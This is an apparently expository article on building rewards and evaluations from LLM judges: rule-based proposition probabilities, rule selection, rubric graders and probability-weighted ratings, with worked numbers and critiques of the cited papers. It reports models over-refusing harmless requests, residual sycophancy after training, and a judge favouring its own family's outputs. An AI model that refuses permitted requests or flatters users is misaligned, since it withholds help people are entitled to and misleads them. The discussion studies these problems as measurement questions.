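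The OpenAI team wanted more control than general principles allow. A principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the definition of harm to the judge. Human annotators with loose instructions also rely on their own judgment. In one OpenAI experiment, annotators who ranked replies about self-harm favored those with a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries.

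### Propositions and their probabilities

OpenAI's example policy covers requests about erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and prescribes one of three types of response. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the assistant can't help. A soft refusal, for users who talk about harming themselves, also acknowledges how the user feels. Harmless requests that only resemble dangerous ones, such as how to steal a base in baseball, should get a full answer.

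A proposition is a statement about a reply that is either true or false, such as "contains judgmental language". Others among the system's 21 propositions state that the reply contains a short apology, cites a policy, law or ethical code, threatens the user, or adds anything beyond a brief refusal. For each proposition, the judge receives a description of the policy, a few worked examples, and an instruction to output only "yes" or "no". Mu and colleagues observed that language models classify narrow statements like these more accurately than they rate a reply against a whole policy.

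The probabilities of the two tokens then give an estimate of how likely the proposition is to be true. The paper doesn't include the formula, though normalizing over yes and no would be the usual choice. The team used a model trained only to be helpful as the judge, because it labelled disallowed content more precisely.

### Adding the answers to the reward

The total reward for a reply is

R_total = R_RM + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

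R_RM is the score from an ordinary reward model, trained on human comparisons of helpfulness alone. Each φ is a feature between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the reply contains judgmental language. Each w is a weight that the team fits in advance. There are 15 such probabilities for prompts that call for a hard refusal, 18 for those that call for a soft refusal, and 13 for those that call for a full answer. Each type of prompt also has five class features, which combine several propositions.

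To fit the weights, the team needed groups of replies with a known order of merit, and it generated them. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model wrote four replies to order. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, these might be one perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults, and one reply with the forbidden content. The policy fixes their ranking. For every pair in which reply a ranks above reply b, the loss is

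max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a))

This is a hinge loss. It is zero when the better reply leads by at least 1, and otherwise it is proportional to the shortfall.

The earlier request for help with a partner's email account can serve as an example, with invented numbers. The reward model gives the plain refusal 1.2 and the lecturing refusal 1.5. The judge's probability of judgmental language is 0.05 for the plain refusal and 0.80 for the lecturing one. If this were the only feature, with weight w, the plain refusal would lead by −0.3 − 0.75w, and the loss would be zero at a weight of −1.73 or below.

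With so few weights, the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category gave a low error rate. Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, spacing them equally from 1 for ideal replies to −1 for replies with disallowed content. Assistants trained with the hand-set weights generally refused more harmless requests than those trained with fitted weights, though some were safer.

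Using the probability instead of a hard answer lets the assistant learn from partial improvements. Suppose the assistant softens its lecture during training, and the probability of judgmental language falls from 0.90 to 0.60. With a weight of −1.73, the reward rises by 0.52. With a hard feature that has its cutoff at 0.5, the reward would stay the same until the probability crossed the cutoff, then rise by 1.73 all at once. Sampled yes/no answers would avoid this problem, and their only drawback would be added noise, as with sampled preference labels.

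### Multiplying rule probabilities

The five class features sort replies as ideal, acceptable in style, unacceptable, illogical, or containing disallowed content. The system calculates the probability of each class by multiplying the probabilities of its propositions, then dividing that product by the sum of the products for all five classes.

Suppose, to simplify, that an ideal refusal has to meet three conditions. The judge gives a probability of 0.95 that the reply contains an apology, 0.90 that it says the assistant can't help, and 0.80 that it is free of judgmental language. Then

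0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684

If the products for the other four classes add up to 0.21, the feature for "ideal" is 0.684 / 0.894 = 0.765.

The product equals the probability that all three conditions hold only if they are independent, and propositions about the same reply seldom are. In the email example, the sentence about a betrayal of trust affects whether the reply is judgmental, whether it goes beyond a brief refusal, and whether it cites an ethical code. Suppose the only uncertainty is whether that sentence amounts to a lecture, and the judge assigns probability 0.70 to the favorable answer on each question. If the three favorable answers are either all correct or all wrong, the reply is free of all three faults with probability 0.70, but the product is 0.34 because it counts the same uncertainty three times.

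With probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, the true joint probability lies between 0.65 and 0.80 whatever the correlation, so the product, 0.684, is a tolerable estimate. The range widens as more conditions are added. OpenAI's policy for hard refusals assigns 14 propositions to classes, and an ideal refusal has to pass on every one. If all 14 had a probability of 0.95 and were included in the product, it would be 0.49, while the true joint probability could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.95.

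Overconfidence compounds in the same way. If the judge gives 0.99 to each of the 14 conditions but only 94% of such answers are right, the product is 0.87, while the true probability is 0.42 even if the conditions are independent. One confident mistake can also rule out a class. If the judge wrongly gives 0.01 to "free of judgmental language" in the three-condition example, the product drops from 0.68 to below 0.01, however well the reply does on the other two.

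Positive correlation makes the product too low, and overconfidence about conditions the reply seems to meet makes it too high. The two errors may partly cancel, but there's no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

Assuming that the propositions are uncorrelated probably matters less for OpenAI's purpose, because the reward only has to rank replies correctly, the fit rescales each feature, and the sum also includes the separate proposition probabilities. A class feature that is too low for every ideal reply does little harm. Errors that vary between replies are worse, since no fixed weight can correct them. Both kinds of error affect a developer who filters a dataset by reading 0.68 as "68% of these replies are ideal", because no fitted weight adjusts that number. With enough hand-labelled replies, a logistic regression on the proposition probabilities could learn the correlations instead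 of assuming there are none.

### What the experiments tested

To tune the judge's prompts, OpenAI researchers labelled 518 generated completions by hand, marking each proposition true or false. They then tested judges of four sizes against these labels. The largest was comparable in size to GPT-4, and the smallest used about 0.001% as much compute. The table gives the judges' accuracy and the share of comparisons in which the full reward ranked a flawed reply above the ideal one.

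| Judge | Mean accuracy on propositions | Misranked, hard refusal | Misranked, soft refusal | Misranked, full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 43.8% | 5.18% | 23.23% | 32.67% |
| Small | 68.1% | 0.85% | 3.54% | 17.33% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.57% | 1.01% | 5.43% |
| Large | 93.6% | 0.28% | 0.51% | 1.52% |

The large judge's accuracy ranged from 82.9% for whether a reply fully complies with the request to 99.6% for threatening language, with 91.2% for judgmental language. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the team tuned the prompts on the same completions. High accuracy on a rare fault is also weak evidence that a judge can detect it. The smallest judge was right about threatening language in only 2.85% of cases, as would happen if it said yes to nearly every reply and almost none contained a threat. In that case, a judge that always said no would be right about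 97% of the time, close to the 97.6% and 97.7% that the small and medium judges achieved.

The first row of the table is odd because the judge was wrong more often than right, yet the reward built from it misranked only about one in twenty of the hard-refusal comparisons. The helpfulness reward model on its own did not separate good refusals from bad ones. One possible explanation is that a judge can say yes to almost everything and still give higher probabilities where yes is correct, say 0.95 against 0.75. Hard labels discard that difference, but a fitted weight can use it. This explanation is a guess. Some of the judge's hard answers may also have been informative, and the team deliberately put faults in the flawed replies, which makes them easier to tell apart from good ones.

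Mu and colleagues never compare the probabilities with hard yes/no features. They use hard labels only in their automated evaluation of the trained assistants, where they convert each probability to a yes or no using cutoffs chosen on the hand-labelled set. Unfortunately, they did not refit the weights on those hard labels and measure the misranking again, which would have taken minutes.

What they do compare is whole training methods. The first baseline had only helpfulness data, and the second added human comparisons for the safety prompts. Researchers on the team then rated replies without knowing which model had written them:

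| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so an assistant can't get a high score by refusing or answering everything. The rule-trained assistant's lead of 5.4 points over the one with human safety data is well outside the standard errors of 0.7 and 1.3, but its lead of 1.3 points over the helpful-only assistant is not. However, only 70 of the 353 prompts in this test called for a hard refusal. The benefit is clearer on a larger set of 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, where Meta's classifier Llama Guard 2 rated 95.2% of the rule-trained assistant's replies safe, against 85.7% for the helpful-only assistant and 98.8%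 for the one with human safety data.

The first version of the human baseline refused every harmless request in the evaluation, because too few of the comparisons for such requests included a low-ranked refusal. The team added refusals to the data, and the table shows results for the corrected version. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the balance of that dataset. The failure also illustrates an advantage of scoring replies directly. When an assistant refuses a harmless request during training, the rule reward penalizes the refusal, whether or not anyone collected an example of it.

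Safety stayed about the same across the four judge sizes, but assistants trained with larger judges refused fewer harmless requests. This fits the last column of the misranking table, where the smallest judge got a third of the comparisons wrong.

### A third answer for rules that do not apply

OpenAI's propositions are few, and the response type determines which ones count. In a long list of general rules, most are irrelevant to a given conversation. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, where they used a pool of 100 rules that GPT-4 had generated. One rule favors replies that avoid "judgmental or condemning language", while others concern voting rights, animal welfare and piracy. Their judge, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, rated each reply on each rule.

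When first asked to write a number between 0 and 1, the judge mostly returned 0, 0.5 or 1. The goal was to find the few rules on which two replies differ most, but with so few distinct scores, many rules tied. The judge was therefore asked whether the reply follows the rule, with "Yes" and "No" as the possible answers, and the normalized probability of "Yes" was used as the score.

This gave graded scores, but the scores fluctuated when the rule was beside the point. Does a reply about cybercrime follow a rule about animal protection? Neither answer is sensible, and a judge that has to pick one may lean either way for trivial reasons. Li and colleagues added "Irrelevant" as a third answer, which drew probability away from the other two, and changed the score to

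s = P(Yes) − P(No)

which runs from −1 to 1. Writing p for the normalized probability of yes, the score is also

s = (P(Yes) + P(No)) × (2p − 1)

The first factor measures how far the judge thinks the rule applies, and the second measures which way the judge leans if it does. Some invented cases show the effect:

| P(Yes) | P(No) | P(Irrelevant) | Normalized p | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
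| 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Normalizing gives 0.80 in both of the top rows, even though the judge rates the rule as irrelevant in one of them. The difference score for that row is almost zero, which is the purpose of including the third answer.

In the bottom rows, two different cases get a score of zero. Probabilities of 0.50 for both yes and no mean that the judge treats the rule as relevant but is evenly split on whether the reply follows it. Probabilities of 0.05 for both mean that it treats the rule as irrelevant. The difference matters little when comparing two replies, since the rule doesn't favor the reply in either case. It matters more for a compliance label, because a person should review the undecided case and can skip the irrelevant one. Storing P(Irrelevant) with the score distinguishes the two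 cases and requires no extra computation.

It is also sometimes unclear whether the third answer applies. In one example from the paper, two replies are drafts of a social media handbook for the armed forces, and only one mentions privacy. Their scores on promoting awareness of privacy rights differ by 0.97. The prompt doesn't specify whether a reply that never mentions privacy should count as irrelevant to that rule or as a failure to follow it.

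Many of the rules are also poorly suited to yes/no questions because they compare responses. They are worded to pick the response that "most thoroughly considers consequences" or "best cites reliable sources", but the judge sees only one reply at a time, so it is unclear what a probability of 0.7 would mean for such a rule.

### Choosing five rules out of 100

For a prompt x and replies A and B, Li and colleagues select the five rules with the highest values of

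|s(A) − s(B)| + γ × similarity(x, rule)

The first term is the gap between the two replies' scores on the rule. The second compares the text of the rule with that of the prompt and favors rules on the same topic. The constant γ, set to 2, balances the two terms.

They justify the first term with a theorem that the rules with the largest gaps carry the most information about which reply is better. The theorem assumes that the rules' votes are independent given the true preference, and that a rule with gap d votes for the better reply with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). A gap of 1 then makes the vote right 73% of the time, and the maximum gap of 2 makes it right 88% of the time. This assumes that larger gaps are more reliable, which depends on how good the judge's probabilities are. Picking the top five of 100 also tends to select gaps that are large by mistake.

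One of their own examples shows signs of this. In it, two replies suggest topics for short videos about pets. The rule on animal welfare has a gap of only 0.04, which is reasonable because both replies follow it. But the five selected rules include privacy-preserving practices, with a gap of 0.53, and the balance between innovation and safety, with a gap of 0.55, and neither seems relevant to pet videos.

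Rating two replies on 100 rules takes 200 calls to the judge. To avoid this, the team trained a small model with 3 billion parameters on 63,000 pairs to predict the five rules directly. For a new pair, the judge then rates each reply on those five rules only, and the reply with the higher average is preferred. A lead of 0.01 produces the same hard preference label as a lead of 1.5, although the team could have turned the lead into a soft target like those in Constitutional AI.

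They further trained an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model on 1,000 pairs labelled this way. Its score on the safety part of RewardBench, a public test of reward models, rose from 92.7 to 95.1, the highest on the leaderboard on January 25, 2025. That part has 740 pairs of replies, so a gain of 2.4 points is about 18 pairs. The new model got about 19 more pairs right among the 136 questions that assistants shouldn't answer, and 8 fewer among the 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from a stronger preference for refusals.

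Other ways of labelling the same pairs did worse:

| Labels from | RewardBench safety score |
|---|---|
| Five rules chosen by GPT-4 | 92.8 |
| Five fixed rules | 92.9 |
| Five random rules for each pair | 93.3 |
| GPT-4's direct choice of the better reply | 93.4 |
| All 100 rules | 93.9 |
| Five rules from the trained selector | 95.1 |

The selector beats using all the rules by about nine pairs. The team also chose the number of rules and the value of γ based on scores on this benchmark. Averaged over two runs, five rules scored 94.9, while three and ten rules both scored 93.9. The one-point advantage of five rules may be partly due to chance.

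A test on Anthropic's public human-labelled comparisons is more persuasive. Li and colleagues relabelled these pairs with their method and trained reward models on both versions. With 5,000 pairs, the model trained on their labels scored 93.7 for safety, against 91.2 for the model trained on human labels. With smaller samples, it led by about one point. The tilt toward refusal reappeared on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where it scored 89.6, against 94.0 for the model trained on human labels.

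Li and colleagues don't compare P(Yes) − P(No) with P(Yes) alone or with hard answers, so their results, like those for OpenAI's system, don't isolate the effect of the read-out. Their reason for not using written numbers is still good, since nobody can pick the five largest gaps out of 100 when most are tied.

### Graders that write down a level

Some recent systems also grade one rule at a time but have the judge assign a level or category. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turns Anthropic's published constitution for its assistant Claude into 329 rubric items. Each item has a definition, a scale with a description of every level, and notes for the grader. The reward is a weighted sum, as in Rule Based Rewards, with weights fitted to rankings that the model itself produced under the constitution. The experiments used 89 of the items. The published data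 include the graders' written reasons.

A middling yes/no probability can mean that the reply partly complies or that the grader is unsure. A scale with described levels can separate the two. If one level describes a mildly judgmental remark, a reply with one such remark belongs at that level. Written reasons let a developer see why a reply lost points and reword the item if the grader misread it.

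The grader can also investigate before it decides. To score sycophancy, for instance, it gets a new reply to the same prompt with the user's stated opinion removed and checks whether the assistant's judgment changes. A token probability read right after the original reply can't reflect this comparison. One read after the investigation would probably be close to 0 or 1, as it usually is once a judge has reasoned to a verdict.

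Gaebler and colleagues found that even a heavy penalty on sycophancy left some of it in the trained models, and they attribute part of the remainder to noisy grading. Their method trains on the highest-scoring reply among several candidates, so a sycophantic reply can win if its sycophancy score happens to be low. They suggest averaging several grading passes, which implies that each pass returns a single level rather than an average over the output distribution. They also had a model score the same replies repeatedly to find items it graded inconsistently. For a judge that answers without reasoning first, a probability near 0.5 could flag many such items in a single call.

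Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, use categories for evaluation instead of training. Their judge reads a rule, a test prompt and a reply, and labels the reply compliant, marginal, a violation, or not applicable. The first three labels score 0, 0.5 and 1, where 1 is the worst. The average leaves out replies labeled not applicable, whereas P(Yes) − P(No) puts them in the middle of the scale. The marginal label still covers both replies that partly comply and replies the judge can't classify.

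Dropping cases lets an assistant avoid violations by declining to engage. Rhodes and Singer report those cases separately. Counting them as violations would have lowered the scores of GPT-4o and two Claude models on OpenAI's published specification by 1.3 to 2.9 points out of 100.

Rhodes and Singer also had two judges from other companies regrade a sample of the stored replies. An assistant's overall compliance score, on a 0-to-1 scale, varied by as much as 0.22 between judges, though the ranking of the assistants hardly changed. On 40 test prompts for the strictest rules in OpenAI's specification, the three judges found violations by GPT-4o in 22.5%, 35.0% and 42.5% of cases. The new judges gave the same label as the original judge about 80 to 85% of the time for the strongest assistants, but only 64% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where agreement was lowest. Rhodes and Singer attribute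 this to borderline replies.

Categories make the scores of borderline replies more volatile. If one judge puts the chance of a violation at 0.45 and another at 0.55, their probabilities differ by 0.10, but their scores differ by 1 if each must choose between compliance and violation. Token probabilities would make these differences smaller but would not remove the disagreement, since a stricter judge also gives lower probabilities of compliance. But categories work with any judge, including those whose interfaces return no token probabilities, and this practical advantage may decide the matter for many developers.

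## Averaging the rating scale: mean against most likely score

A written rating from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10 has finer steps than Rhodes and Singer's categories, but it still doesn't show how close the judge came to writing another number. The expected score, which weights each rating by its probability, recovers that information. Nearly all tests of the expected score concern summaries or the general quality of replies, so they are only indirect evidence about rule compliance.

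### Why whole-number ratings tie

*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's models to rate news summaries and chatbot replies. On some tasks, most of the ratings were a single number, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The models also wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. Summaries of different quality therefore often got the same score.

The G-Eval prompt contains a description of the task, a definition of the criterion (coherence, for example), and a list of evaluation steps that a model wrote from that definition. The article, the summary and a form with a blank for the score follow. Liu and colleagues call the evaluation steps a chain of thought, but the steps are general instructions, and the judge doesn't reason about the particular summary before rating it.

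G-Eval's final score is the expected score. In the paper's illustration, a summary of a football story gets 2.59.

GPT-3.5's interface returned token probabilities, but GPT-4's did not, so the team sampled 20 ratings from GPT-4 at a temperature of 1 and used each rating's share as its probability. This method works with any judge, but it is noisy. The refusal to help with a partner's email account had an expected score of 3.63 and a variance of 0.81, so an average of 20 ratings would have a standard error of 0.20. If another reply had the same variance and a true expected score 0.1 higher, the sampled averages would put the two replies in the wrong order about a third of the time. A rating with a probability of 0.05 would be missing from 36% of sets of 20 ratings.

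Liu and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of news summaries, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Weighting by probability raised the correlation from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. Sampling noise may explain part of GPT-4's smaller gain.

A second measure, Kendall's tau, got worse for GPT-4, falling from 0.446 to 0.418. Tau counts the pairs of summaries that the judge and people put in the same order, subtracts those they put in opposite orders, and divides by a total. Liu and colleagues blame ties, which count as neither. A small example shows how this can happen with tau-b, a common version that also shrinks the divisor when there are ties. Suppose people rank five summaries, which make ten pairs, while the judge gives three of them a 4 and two a 3. Six pairs then have different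 ratings, and say the judge gets five of them right:

tau-b = (5 − 1) / √(10 × 6) = 0.52

If fractional scores separate the four tied pairs, tau rises to 0.60 when they order three of the pairs correctly and falls to 0.40 when they order only two correctly. They must order about 65% of the tied pairs correctly for tau to stay the same, so a finer score can do better than chance on those pairs and still lower tau.

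Ties remained common with later judges. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate two replies to each of 5,000 prompts, one reply at a time. GPT-4 had already preferred one reply in each pair. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters rated the preferred reply higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so it tied 42.5%. InternLM2.5 tied 69%. Most replies seem good in isolation, and some judges gave even the rejected ones an average between 7 and 8 out of 10.

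The written ratings also changed from run to run. When Girrbach and colleagues sampled ten ratings per reply at a temperature of 0.7, the most consistent judges gave their most frequent rating 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent only 40% to 50%. An expected score computed from token probabilities avoids this variation.

Averaging can't correct a bias that shifts the whole distribution. G-Eval with GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5's summaries above human-written ones even when human judges preferred the human-written ones. Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained on such scores could shift toward the judge's own preferences.

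### Which pairs the mean decides

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, by Victor Wang, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi, compares the expected score (the mean) with the most likely rating (the mode). The judges were GPT-4o and three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which was built for grading. They judged 2,985 pairs of replies from RewardBench and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions. Human judges had agreed unanimously on each of the MT-Bench pairs.

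The experiments used three formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge rated each reply alone from 1 to 9. In pairwise scoring, it rated both replies in one prompt, and in pairwise ranking it only stated which was better. Picking the right reply earned one point, and a tie earned half a point. The mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons, which covered every combination of four judges, three formats, prompts with and without reasoning, and five groups of reply pairs (four from RewardBench, plus MT-Bench).

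These comparisons share judges and data, so they amount to far fewer than 120 independent trials. The sizes of the gains are more informative. This table shows accuracy in percent for pointwise scoring without reasoning, with the mode first and the mean second.

| Judge | Reasoning pairs | Safety pairs | RewardBench overall | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3 → 88.0 | 88.5 → 89.7 | 84.0 → 88.0 | 80.5 → 83.2 |
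| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.8 → 81.9 | 78.2 → 80.8 | 72.2 → 79.3 | 71.9 → 81.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.4 → 77.5 | 75.7 → 79.6 | 62.7 → 72.1 | 66.2 → 74.0 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 58.2 → 77.6 | 73.4 → 76.6 | 66.0 → 75.2 | 73.5 → 81.6 |

Almost all of the mean's gain comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and the mean picked the right reply in 72% of those. Since a tie scores half a point, breaking them accounts for 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points gained. Llama's most likely ratings tied on 35% of the pairs, and the mean was right in 69% of those, which accounts for 6.7 of its 7.1 points. On the remaining pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate.

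The safety pairs are the closest to rule compliance. On those 740 pairs, using the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy by only 1.2 points, or about nine more correct answers, and by 1.0 point when it reasoned first. When the small models reasoned first, the mean didn't help on safety. Mistral's accuracy stayed at 79.9%, while Prometheus's fell from 65.9% to 65.7% and Llama's from 76.2% to 73.0%.

The gain may be small because many safety pairs contain a refusal and an answer, which a judge seldom rates the same. Two refusals that differ by one judgmental sentence might tie much more often, so using the mean would help more. In addition, the judge rated overall quality, including helpfulness, accuracy and ethicality, and its prompt contained no specific rule.

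Using the mean instead of the mode makes less difference when the judge rates both replies in one prompt. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's overall RewardBench accuracy in that format was 87.4% with the mode and 87.6% with the mean, while Llama's was 75.2% with the mode and 76.8% with the mean.

In pairwise ranking, it is important to combine the two orders of the replies before choosing a winner. When Llama reasoned first and then chose between "better", "equal" and "worse", combining its most likely verdict from each order gave an accuracy of 56.7%, because contradictory verdicts cancelled to a tie. Averaging the probabilities from both orders and then taking the most likely verdict gave 73.1%. The judge often favored a reply because of its position, but more strongly when that reply was also the better one.

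Ties also cause ratings to contradict direct comparisons. In TrustJudge, Wang and colleagues count a pair as inconsistent if the judge's separate ratings disagree with its direct comparison, including when the ratings tie but the comparison has a clear winner. On 10,800 pairs judged by Llama-3.1-70B, replacing written ratings from 1 to 5 with an expected score on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100, cut the inconsistent share from 23.32% to 14.89%. Wang and colleagues attribute the original conflicts mainly to information that discrete ratings discard.

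This measure favors any method that breaks ties, though. When the ratings tie but the comparison has a winner, breaking the tie at random would remove the conflict half the time. The drop also combines the effects of averaging and the finer scale. A judge can also be consistent across both formats and still be wrong.

The TrustJudge formula, as printed, applies a softmax to probabilities, although the accompanying description uses logits at that step. Anyone who reimplements the printed formula on a scale from 1 to 100 would get a score of 51 from a judge certain of a 90. Dividing each rating's probability by the total for all ratings avoids the problem.

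### How strongly one reply is better

Accuracy rewards a judge for picking the right reply and ignores how strongly it prefers that reply. To measure the strength, Wang, Zhang and Choi convert the rating distributions X₁ and X₂ of two replies into one number between −1 and 1:

E[X₁ − X₂] / (E|X₁ − X₂| + σ(X₁ − X₂))

The numerator is the difference between the expected scores, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the ratings. The same difference in expected scores therefore counts for less when the ratings are more uncertain.

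In the first section's rating example, the email refusal and the other reply had expected scores of 3.63 and 4.29, but both had a most likely rating of 4, so they tie when compared by mode. The formula gives 0.66 / (0.98 + 1.12) = 0.31 in favor of the second reply, or 0.66 when rescaled to 0–1.

Wang, Zhang and Choi then take the mean squared error between this number and the human preference, so lower is better. On RewardBench, where every pair has a clear winner, this error is the Brier score, and a judge that always answered 0.5 would get 0.25.

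| Judge | RewardBench, mode | RewardBench, mean | MT-Bench, mode | MT-Bench, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.118 | 0.102 | 0.145 | 0.097 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.192 | 0.155 | 0.142 | 0.104 |

The squared errors for MT-Bench cover all 1,814 pairs, including those on which people disagreed, and are measured against the average human vote. The mode can only represent certainty or a tie, so it does badly whenever the votes split. This may be why GPT-4o's relative improvement is larger on MT-Bench.

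Another method takes the chance that a rating drawn for the first reply beats one drawn for the second, minus the chance of the reverse. For GPT-4o, its error was slightly lower than the mean's on RewardBench (0.096) and slightly higher on MT-Bench (0.103). Both methods are much better than the mode on these data, but neither gives the probability that a single reply complies with a rule.

### Marking a reply down for a chance of a low rating

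A developer who filters training data may lose more by keeping a bad reply than by discarding a good one. The expected score weights the two errors equally, since a chance of a high rating can offset a chance of a low one. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested two more cautious scores.

The risk-averse mean subtracts the lower semi-deviation from the expected score. This is a kind of standard deviation that counts only ratings below the mean:

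σ₋ = √E[max(E[X] − X, 0)²]

The first-percentile score is the lowest rating at which the cumulative probability reaches 1%, so a reply gets the worst rating if that rating has at least a 1% probability.

Compare the email refusal, which has a 10% chance of a rating of 1 or 2, with an invented reply that has the same expected score but no such chance:

| Rating probabilities | Expected score | Risk-averse mean | First percentile |
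|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 on 1, 0.08 on 2, 0.30 on 3, 0.45 on 4, 0.15 on 5 | 3.63 | 2.94 | 1 |
| 0.37 on 3, 0.63 on 4 | 3.63 | 3.25 | 3 |

Without reasoning, the risk-averse mean slightly raised RewardBench accuracy, from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o gained 0.2 points and Llama lost 0.1. When the judges reasoned first, the penalty did not change their RewardBench accuracy.

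Among the methods that give a whole-number score, the first percentile beat the median in three of four tests. The largest difference was on MT-Bench with Llama as the judge, where the first percentile was right 79.2% of the time and the median 73.9%.

These tests give a correct answer the same credit regardless of which reply was dangerous to pick, so they may understate the value of caution in a filter. The first-percentile score also depends on very small probabilities, which are hard to check against labelled data. Sampling ratings is no substitute for reading these probabilities directly, because 20 samples would miss a rating with a 1% probability about 82% of the time.

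### Reasoning narrows the distribution

In half of these experiments, the judge gave a short explanation before its rating. Explaining first narrowed the distribution in every combination of judge, format and dataset for which Wang, Zhang and Choi report the spread. For GPT-4o's pointwise ratings on RewardBench, the average standard deviation fell from 0.103 without reasoning to 0.039 with it on a scale converted to 0 to 1, or from about 0.8 to 0.3 points on the original scale of 1 to 9. Bai and colleagues clamped their labels because of the same effect.

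The narrowing follows from when the software reads the probabilities. Over all the explanations that the judge might write, the variance of the rating has two parts:

Var(rating) = E[Var(rating | explanation)] + Var(E[rating | explanation])

The first part is the uncertainty that remains after an explanation, and the second is the disagreement between explanations. A judge that writes one explanation and then rates the reply shows only the uncertainty that remains after that explanation.

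Removing the explanation helped the mean more than the mode. Llama's RewardBench accuracy rose from 72.7% to 79.3% with the mean, and from 69.6% to 72.2% with the mode. Averaged over the four judges, the gain was 6.5 points with the mean and 1.4 with the mode. GPT-4o gained 0.6 points with the mean but lost 1.1 with the mode, so a developer who uses only GPT-4o's most likely score would do slightly better by keeping the explanation.

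Without reasoning, the mean's accuracy on the safety pairs rose from 73.0% to 80.8% for Llama and from 65.7% to 76.6% for Prometheus, but fell by 0.6 points for GPT-4o and 0.3 points for Mistral.

Pairwise ranking by the small models was the exception. Without reasoning, Llama's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 68.6% on RewardBench, and Prometheus's fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, well below chance. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing two replies takes a more capable judge, so a small one gains more from reasoning than it loses in gradation. Rating both replies in one prompt largely avoided the problem, and Prometheus reached 80.9% on MT-Bench this way without reasoning. Writing a number for each reply may have served as an intermediate step.

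Some behavior rules take several steps to apply. For example, a rule might allow exact drug doses only if the system prompt identifies the user as a clinician and the drug is not on a list of exceptions. A judge that gives its rating immediately has to check both conditions without writing out any reasoning. It may spread its probability across many ratings just because it hasn't worked out the answer, and averaging those ratings won't make up for the missing reasoning.

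However, the evidence doesn't show that such rules need written reasoning. RewardBench's reasoning pairs contain mathematics and code, where an explanation should help most, but Llama's pointwise accuracy with the mean was 81.9% without an explanation and 70.2% with one. GPT-4o also did slightly better without one, at 88.0% against 87.0%. But the explanations were brief, the team tried only one reasoning prompt per format, and these 2024 judges did not reason at length as many newer models do. A 2026 reasoning model might benefit much more from written reasoning.

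For the drug-dose rule, a developer could split the conditions into separate questions, as OpenAI did with its propositions, and read a probability for each. The developer could instead average over several chains of reasoning, as Bai and colleagues tried, but Wang, Zhang and Choi didn't test this. The developer could compare the two methods on a few hundred hand-labelled replies to see which works better for a given rule.

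### Weighted ratings, yes-probabilities and probes

Girrbach and colleagues also compared the expected score with the probability the judge gave to "yes" when asked whether a reply was good, and with a linear probe trained on the judge's activations at the position of the rating. The table shows how often each method scored the preferred reply higher, averaged over ten sets of pairs. The written ratings run from 1 to 10, and ties between them were broken at random.

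| Judge | Written rating | Weighted rating | P(yes) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

For the first three judges, the weighted rating was better than the written one by four to six points. One of the ten sets, with 221 comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, is closer to rule compliance than most. On that set, the same three judges gained five or six points, more than GPT-4o gained on the RewardBench safety pairs. But that gain is only 11 to 13 pairs, and harmlessness is just one of the criteria.

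The weighted ratings failed completely with Prometheus, which didn't follow the prompt to give only a rating. Its 0% reflects this failure to extract ratings and doesn't measure its judgment. Qwen3's failure is harder to spot because the method still returned a score for each reply. When Girrbach and colleagues ranked replies from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts, Qwen3's weighted ratings correlated at −0.15 with a ranking by GPT-5-Mini, compared with 0.40 for its written ratings.

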